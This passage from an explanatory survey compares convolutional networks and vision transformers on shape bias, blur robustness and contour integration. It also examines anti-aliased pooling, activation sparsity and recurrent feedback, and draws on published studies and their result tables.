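### Attention between distant patches

A transformer doesn't need large filters to connect distant parts of a picture. A common version cuts a 224-pixel photograph into 14 × 14 = 196 patches and represents each one by a list of numbers. In every layer, it computes a score s(i, j) for each pair of patches, which measures how relevant patch j is to patch i. It then updates patch i with a weighted sum over all the patches, with the weights

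w(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k))

Suppose a picture had only three patches to compare with a cat's ear, and their scores were 2 for the tail, 1 for some nearby fur and 0 for a sofa. The weights would be 67%, 24% and 9%. The formula contains no term for distance, so the tail can affect the ear in the first layer, however far away it is. Training determines the scores, so a transformer can also learn to attend mostly to nearby patches.

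Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues compared four of these transformers with a ResNet-50 in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021). All five networks had trained on the full ImageNet collection and then on its usual 1,000 classes. The transformers had a higher shape bias and, on the cue-conflict pictures, higher error consistency with people.

A more detailed measure gave the opposite result. Error consistency records whether two observers fail on the same pictures, but not what they mistake them for. Tuli and colleagues therefore counted all 16 × 15 = 240 kinds of mistake, such as "car" for a truck or "dog" for a truck, and turned the counts into shares, p for the network and q for people. They measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon distance:

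JS = √( (D(p, m) + D(q, m)) / 2 )

Here m is the average of p and q, and D(p, m) = Σ p · log(p / m). The distance is 0 if the two observers make each kind of mistake equally often, and it grows as those frequencies differ more. Although the transformers had a higher shape bias than the ResNet, their mistakes were less like people's by this measure.

The transformers were also several times larger than the ResNet, which may account for part of their higher shape bias. A bigger problem with many other comparisons is that they compare transformers trained on hundreds of millions of web images with CNNs trained on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that larger training sets improved robustness more than a new architecture did, so such comparisons can't isolate the effect of attention.

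The difference between CNNs and transformers can disappear when they are trained on the same images. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested networks on objects whose contours had been broken into dots or short line segments, which have to be joined up to reveal the object. Among networks trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, CNNs were right 32.5% of the time and transformers 31.2%, a gap that could be due to chance. People recognise such objects better from segments than from dots, because segments show the direction of the contour. CNNs scored 10.1 points higher with segments than with dots, and transformers 7.8 points higher, so attention didn't help the networks join up contours either. Hermann and colleagues had similarly found that replacing convolution with local attention hardly changed a ResNet-50's shape bias.

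Recent transformers contain information about shape. According to *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), simple classifiers could predict from the transformers' internal values which side of an edge belongs to an object. In several models, this still worked when the researchers randomised the textures. The models used cues that people also use, such as whether one region surrounds another and whether a region's outline is convex. The result held for transformers trained with labels, without labels and with captions. These findings show that the information is present, but not that the transformers rely on it to name objects.

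### A transformer that loses more under blur

In *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis*, Kagiyama, Nagasaka and colleagues (2026) compared architectures on 40-pixel-wide microscope pictures of single cells from 303 colorectal cancer specimens. They trained eight networks from scratch, including a small transformer that divides each picture into 25 patches. They also tested large pretrained models, including UNI, a transformer with 303 million weights, whose last block they retrained for the task.

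The table gives results for three of the networks. The F1 score combines how many cells of each type a network finds with how often its labels are right, and a perfect score is 1. The last column gives the drop in F1 score under blur as a share of the score without blur.

| Network | No blur | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1.6 | Loss at σ = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ResNet | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 20% |
| Small transformer | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 35% |
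| UNI | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 40% |

On a picture this small, σ = 1.6 is a strong blur, equivalent to about σ = 9 on a photograph 224 pixels wide. The small transformer was the most accurate at every level of blur, but its accuracy fell by about three times as many points as the ResNet's. Kagiyama and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy on sharp pictures doesn't imply greater robustness.

The ResNet's score had less room to fall because it already misidentified many of the sharp pictures. The cells it did identify were probably the easier ones, which may also be easier to recognise when blurred. For someone choosing a network, the final score matters more than the size of the drop, and the transformer's was higher. These results may not apply to photographs of objects, because a single cell has few distant parts to combine.

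On photographs, Liu and colleagues' comparison of CLIP transformers with CLIP ResNets was more favourable to attention.

### Two animals from the same 16 pieces

A network can classify cue-conflict pictures by shape without recognising how the parts fit together. In 2025, Doshi and colleagues tested for this recognition more directly with visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces in different arrangements. For example, the same pieces might form a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other.

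The researchers made the pairs with an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. At every step, the generator estimated the noise twice, once for the picture as a wolf and once for the picture with its squares rearranged as an elephant. They put the squares of the second estimate back into the original order, added the two estimates and used the sum to update the picture. After many steps, the same squares formed a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other.

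The 72 pairs of pictures cover nine kinds of animal. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both pictures correctly, so random guessing succeeds 1 time in 81, or about 1.2%. A network that ignored the arrangement of the pieces would give both pictures the same answer and score zero.

| Network | Type | Training | Both pictures right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | CNN | Labels | 5.5% |
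| ResNet-50 | CNN | Labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | Labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Transformer | Pictures without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Transformer | Captioned web pictures | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Transformer | Captioned web pictures | 77.8% |

The best networks came close to the people in the study, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask.

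The most useful comparison is between two versions of ViT-B/16, one trained with labels and the other with captions. They have essentially the same architecture and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (76.4% and 75.0%), but the label-trained version solved 17 pairs and the caption-trained version solved 56. The label-trained version solved only five more pairs than ResNet-50, so attention between distant patches brought little benefit by itself, and the training made most of the difference. The caption-trained version also had a much larger training set, and the comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of captions. All the caption-trained models that Doshi and colleagues list are transformers, so a CNN with the same training might do equally well.

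Training on repainted photographs and adversarial training both raise shape bias, but they improved anagram scores little or not at all. Across all 86 networks, shape bias explained about 41% of the variation in the anagram score.

An earlier test by the same group gave a similar result. *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2024) scored networks on how stable their internal values are when a picture moves, rotates or changes size, minus how stable they are when its pieces are scrambled. A perfect score is 1. Training a ResNet-50 on repainted photographs raised its score only from 0.242 to 0.250, even though its shape bias rose greatly.

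A network might solve anagrams by using the seams, where different pieces meet in each arrangement. BagNets can combine information across a seam but not across the whole picture, and their scores of 1.4% to 5.5% suggest that these local clues aren't enough. BagNets are also less accurate on ordinary photographs, which may lower their anagram scores somewhat.

Doshi and colleagues tested whether DINOv2 uses distant patches by restricting its attention in one layer at a time. The anagram score fell sharply, especially in the middle layers, when each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps, but it hardly changed when each patch could attend only to patches farther away. The label-trained ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches.

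Allowing only nearby attention cuts off about 95% of the patches in DINOv2, while allowing only distant attention cuts off about 5%. This is because DINOv2 divides a picture into 256 patches, and at most 13 of them lie within two steps of any given patch, counting the patch itself. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from how many patches were removed rather than how far away they were. But the label-trained transformer was affected less, despite almost the same imbalance, so DINOv2 probably depends more on long-range attention.

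The researchers also compared how similarly each network represented different pictures at each layer. In EVA-CLIP, pictures made of the same pieces were the most similar in the early layers. Just past the middle of the network, pictures of the same animal started to become more similar, and by the last layer sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, pictures made of the same pieces remained the most similar through the last layer, even when they showed different animals.

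Networks with higher anagram scores were also more robust to noise (correlation 0.81) and relied more on the object than on its background (0.76). The corresponding correlations for shape bias were lower, at 0.62 and 0.32. Doshi and colleagues didn't test blur, so it's unclear whether recognising the arrangement of parts also helps a network with blurred pictures.

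## Do changes to pooling, activation or feedback help?

A wide view lets a network combine distant parts of a picture, but the result also depends on what happens to the responses between layers. Researchers have changed how a CNN shrinks its feature maps, how many responses it passes on, and whether signals can travel sideways or backwards as well as forwards. Shrinking the maps more smoothly makes networks slightly more accurate and more robust to noise, but helps little with blur. Passing on only the strongest responses can make networks rely more on shape, though the benefit has not extended to every kind of picture. CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops, behaves almost exactly like an ordinary ResNet-50 on cue-conflict pictures.

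### Anti-aliased pooling

A CNN shrinks its feature maps by skipping positions. Suppose one row of a map contains a fine pattern that repeats every three positions:

1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0

If the network keeps only every second value, the row becomes

1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0

The remaining values are two positions apart, so the pattern now repeats every six original positions. Fine detail has turned into a coarse pattern that wasn't in the picture. This error is called aliasing, and it also makes wheels seem to spin backwards in films.

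The standard remedy is to blur before skipping. If each value gives way to half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, the original row becomes 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and so on. Keeping every second value then gives

0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25

The false pattern remains, but at a quarter of its original contrast. A wider average, with weights of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16, reduces the contrast to a sixteenth of the original.

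Many designers had given up this kind of smoothing because max pooling produced more accurate networks. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, showed that a network can combine smoothing with max pooling. Max pooling takes the largest value in each neighbourhood and then skips positions, and the blur can be applied between these two steps.

Zhang illustrates the benefit with the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max pooling over pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but if the row shifts by one position, it gives 1, 1, 1, 1. With the blur in between, the two results are 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer to each other. Adding the blur also works for convolutions that skip positions.

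The table shows its effect on a ResNet-50 with the five-value filter. The last four rows give error rates on ImageNet-C, so lower is better.

| Measure | Ordinary | Anti-aliased |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| Same answer for two shifted copies | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| Error under noise (three kinds) | 71.3% | 66.9% |
| Error under blur (four kinds) | 65.0% | 63.6% |
| Error under pixelation | 55.2% | 50.8% |
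| Error under all 15 kinds of damage | 60.6% | 58.1% |

The blur adds no learned weights, yet it raises accuracy almost as much as doubling the number of layers, which adds 1.2 points. It also raised accuracy and stability in the other architectures Zhang tested on ImageNet, including AlexNet, VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2.

Most of the small gain on blurred pictures may reflect a better network, because the error on undamaged photographs also fell by 0.9 points. Under motion blur, the error rose slightly, from 61.4% to 61.6%. A narrower, three-value filter did better on defocus, lowering the error by 3 points. Large gains would be surprising, since a blurred photograph has little fine detail left to alias. Noise consists largely of fine detail, so smoothing the maps removes more of it.

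Zhang didn't measure shape bias. In a VGG network trained on small pictures, the learned filters became smoother throughout. The network may therefore rely less on fine detail, but smooth filters can respond to coarse textures as well as to outlines. Greater stability under shifts isn't evidence of a preference for shape either. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes a way of choosing which positions to keep that makes a network perfectly stable under shifts without blurring.

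*Frequency Pooling* (2021) points out that Zhang's filters reduce aliasing but don't eliminate it, as the row of numbers above shows. Zhang also left the first convolution of ResNet-50 unfiltered to save computation, although that layer skips positions in the photograph itself, where the detail is finest.

In a later version of *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), Azulay and Weiss found that anti-aliased networks were stable on pictures similar to the training photographs, but moving an unusual picture by a single pixel still changed the answer up to 20% of the time. They suspect the cause is the step that replaces negative responses with zero. This step cuts off part of a smooth wave and leaves sharp corners, which add new fine detail after the blur. Silhouettes and cue-conflict pictures are also unlike the training photographs,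 so anti-aliasing may help least on the pictures researchers use to test for shape.

### Keeping only the strongest responses

In recordings from the surface layers of a monkey's V1, only 4 to 6 of about 1,000 cells responded strongly to any one natural image. Li, Li and colleagues asked whether such sparse activity could help explain the human preference for shape in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023). They added a step called Top-K to CNNs. It keeps the K responses furthest from zero in each feature map and sets the rest to zero. With K at 10%, a 14 × 14 map keeps about 20 of its 196 values.

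An invented example shows how this could favour shape. Suppose a filter gives a response of 9 at 5 positions along a cat's ear and a response of 1 at 150 positions in its fur. The fur contributes 150 of the total of 195, or 77%. If only the 20 strongest responses remain, the ear still contributes 45 but the fur contributes only 15, so the ear makes up 75% of the new total. The method depends on parts of the shape producing stronger responses than the texture does.

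To test this assumption, Li and colleagues used the texture method of Gatys and colleagues on VGG-16. When they left out the strongest responses, the pictures lost much of their structure and looked more like pure texture. When they adjusted pictures to match only the strong responses, the pictures showed the layout of the scene with few details. Matching only the weak responses reproduced local texture. These results look persuasive, but they rest on visual inspection of examples.

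Li and colleagues then added Top-K to AlexNet and VGG-16 without retraining and tested the networks on the cue-conflict pictures. When the networks kept 10% or 20% of their responses, their shape bias matched or exceeded that of the best transformers in the comparison. However, the scores varied widely between categories. A few categories, such as bottles and clocks, reached the human level with the right setting, but the best setting for a category is known only after testing.

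A higher ratio could also mean that the network had lost its ability to recognise textures. Removing 80% or 90% of a trained network's responses is a drastic change, and Kim and colleagues found that another kind of internal damage raises shape bias misleadingly. As they reduced the numerical precision of ResNets from 32 bits down to 2, shape bias on the style-transfer pictures rose, while accuracy on ordinary photographs dropped. On REFINED-BIAS, the networks became less sensitive to both shape and texture.

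Training with Top-K in place gives better evidence, because the network can adapt to it. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on two sets of ten ImageNet categories, chosen for their distinctive shapes, and kept 20% of the responses at one point in the network. They tested each network on ordinary photographs and on versions repainted in unrelated styles.

| Network | Set 1, photographs | Set 1, repainted | Set 2, photographs | Set 2, repainted |
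|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 87.8% | 49.3% | 81.3% | 52.4% |
| with Top-K | 89.4% | 55.4% | 83.4% | 59.7% |
| with Top-K, equal strengths | 84.9% | 56.8% | 75.5% | 53.1% |

Top-K raised accuracy on repainted pictures by 6 to 7 points, and accuracy on photographs rose by about 2 points instead of falling. This time the loss of texture recognition can't explain the gain on repainted pictures, because the score counts correct answers. But this score measures how well a network classifies pictures that lack their usual texture, which is different from following shape when the texture belongs to another category.

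In the last row of the table, Li and colleagues replaced all the surviving responses in a map with their average. This kept the positions of the strong responses but removed the differences in strength between them. Accuracy on repainted pictures stayed at or above that of the ordinary network, which suggests that much of the useful information lies in the positions. Accuracy on photographs fell by 3 to 6 points.

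Sparsity can also come from training instead of a fixed cutoff. Jeon and colleagues (2025) studied the kind that an L1 penalty induces. Such a penalty adds a term to the training error:

E = E_label + λ · Σ |a|

The sum runs over the values a that should become sparse, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Shrinking a value from 0.1 to 0 lowers the penalty by the same amount as shrinking one from 5 to 4.9, so training tends to remove small values that contribute little and keep large ones that contribute more. Unlike Top-K, the penalty doesn't fix in advance how many values stay nonzero.

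In Kayyam's experiment with tiny squares and circles, the sparse CNN was as accurate as the ordinary one on the usual pictures and substantially better both when the textures were swapped and when only the shape remained. The advantage disappeared on textured versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothes).

Kayyam concludes that suppressing local responses isn't the same as representing global shape. This fits how Top-K works, since it selects strong responses but doesn't relate one position to another. A few strong responses at the corners can distinguish a square from a circle, but a network has to represent how several strokes fit together to distinguish a 3 from an 8. Li and colleagues' successes also came from categories with distinctive shapes, so sparsity may help mainly where a few striking parts are enough to identify the object.

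The failure on digits and clothes doesn't rule out a wider benefit. Li and colleagues warn that results can differ drastically with the type of image, the architecture, the layer and the share of responses kept. Another setting might have worked better on Kayyam's images.

### Lateral and top-down connections

Kayyam considers feedback a more promising remedy than sparsity. Besides its top-down connections from later areas to earlier ones, the visual cortex has lateral connections between cells in the same area. A network with such loops is called recurrent, and it processes the same picture over several time steps. In Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, each layer i receives the following input at step t, leaving out normalisation and noise:

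input(i, t) = B · h(i − 1, t) + L · h(i, t − 1) + T · h(i + 1, t − 1)

Here h stands for a layer's responses, and B, L and T are the filters for the bottom-up, lateral and top-down connections.

Lateral connections could join the fragments of a broken contour. Suppose a cat's back appears as a dashed line, and three neighbouring units respond to horizontal edges. The outer two lie on dashes and respond with 1, while the middle one lies on a gap and responds with 0. If each unit passes 40% of its response to each neighbour along the line, the middle unit rises to 0.8 at the next step. A unit on a gap beside a single stray dash would reach only 0.4. Over several steps, aligned fragments strengthen one another and the activity spreads along the contour. A later layer that has detected the whole back could then send signals down to strengthen the back's edges and weaken those of the background.

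Both ideas have biological support. V1 cells respond strongly to aligned fragments. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (2016), Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck cite recordings from monkeys in which feedback helps separate an object from its background. They found CNNs about 20% worse than people at recognising silhouettes, and considered the lack of feedback a fundamental limitation.

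In 2018, Linsley and colleagues built a network with lateral connections that learned to follow line segments across a picture, a task that ordinary CNNs struggled to learn. Butkus and colleagues built a network that varies the number of steps it uses for each picture. It used more steps when more of the object was covered, although it had never been trained on partly covered objects. The time it took on a picture also correlated with people's reaction times. These results suggest that extra steps help with difficult pictures, but not that they make a network rely more on shape.

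### A recurrent network on cue-conflict pictures

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) reports the most direct test. It examined CORnet-S, a recurrent network that had the best score on Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares networks with recordings from monkeys' brains and with behaviour. The table shows how often each observer named the shape, and how consistent its errors on the cue-conflict pictures were with those of people.

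| Observer | Cue-conflict | Edge drawings | Silhouettes | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 78% | 87% | 75% | 0.331 |
| CORnet-S | 18% | 25% | 46% | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 | 18% | 14% | 54% | 0.068 |
| AlexNet | 19% | 29% | 43% | 0.080 |

CORnet-S named the shape in cue-conflict pictures no more often than ResNet-50 did, and its errors were no more like people's. The two networks' errors agreed closely, with an error consistency of 0.711. CORnet-S did better than ResNet-50 on edge drawings, but so did AlexNet, which has no recurrence. On photographs with increasingly strong distortions, CORnet-S again behaved like ResNet-50 and not like people.

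Retraining made much more difference. Geirhos and colleagues found that a CNN trained on repainted photographs had an error consistency with people of 0.195 on the cue-conflict pictures, almost three times that of CORnet-S.

One reason may be that recurrence can perform the same kind of calculation as added depth. For example, a network that applies one layer four times is similar to a network with four layers that share their weights. CORnet-S also lacks connections from later areas back to earlier ones, so its result is only weak evidence about the effect of top-down feedback.

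### Joining contours without feedback

Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, showed that a CNN can join fragments into a contour without recurrent connections. They took CNNs trained on ImageNet and trained them further to detect contours. The networks learned to do this well, and in a human-like way, provided that their receptive fields grew gradually from layer to layer. Their sensitivity was closest to people's when this extra training focused on gentle curves, with a bend of about 20 degrees.

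*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* reached a similar conclusion from a much larger comparison of 50 people with 1,038 models. People recognised half of the objects when only 35% of the contour fragments remained, while most models without extra training barely beat chance. Training set size strongly predicted a model's score (correlation 0.81), and architecture mattered relatively little. GPT-4o came close to human performance. CORnet-S was the only recurrent family among the 13 tested, so the comparison can't measure what recurrence adds, but it does show that early lateral connections aren't necessary.

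The same researchers trained ResNet-18s on ImageNet photographs together with fragmented pictures. These networks had a higher shape bias than a ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs, but did slightly worse on full-colour pictures. Learning to join contours can therefore raise shape bias in an ordinary CNN. The link with blur is less clear. Among 50 models, those that gained more from fragments with a visible direction were also more accurate on ImageNet-C (correlation 0.67), but that figure averages over blur, noise and all the other kinds of damage.

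### How much feedback did people use?

If feedback explained why people follow shape, preventing it should weaken that preference. The human experiments came close to testing this. Wolff and colleagues note that the 200-millisecond views and noise masks were meant to suppress feedback as far as possible, yet people still followed shape almost every time. The participants who joined contour fragments in the 2025 comparison also had only 200 milliseconds before a mask. A lack of slow feedback is therefore unlikely to be the main reason CNNs differ from people on these pictures.

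Faster loops could still contribute, because a mask can't undo processing that happened before it appeared. Butkus and colleagues estimate that the brain can take about 100 sequential steps per second. At that rate, about 20 fit into 200 milliseconds, four times as many as their network can take. Lateral signals between neighbouring cells could make several exchanges in that time.

The brief views also limit what the CORnet-S result can show. A network that used long-lasting feedback well might resemble people who have time to study a picture, but these participants had no such time. The network could be better at recognising heavily blurred or partly hidden objects without any gain in error consistency with them. To find out whether feedback helps with such pictures, researchers would have to compare recurrent networks with people under both short, masked views and long ones.
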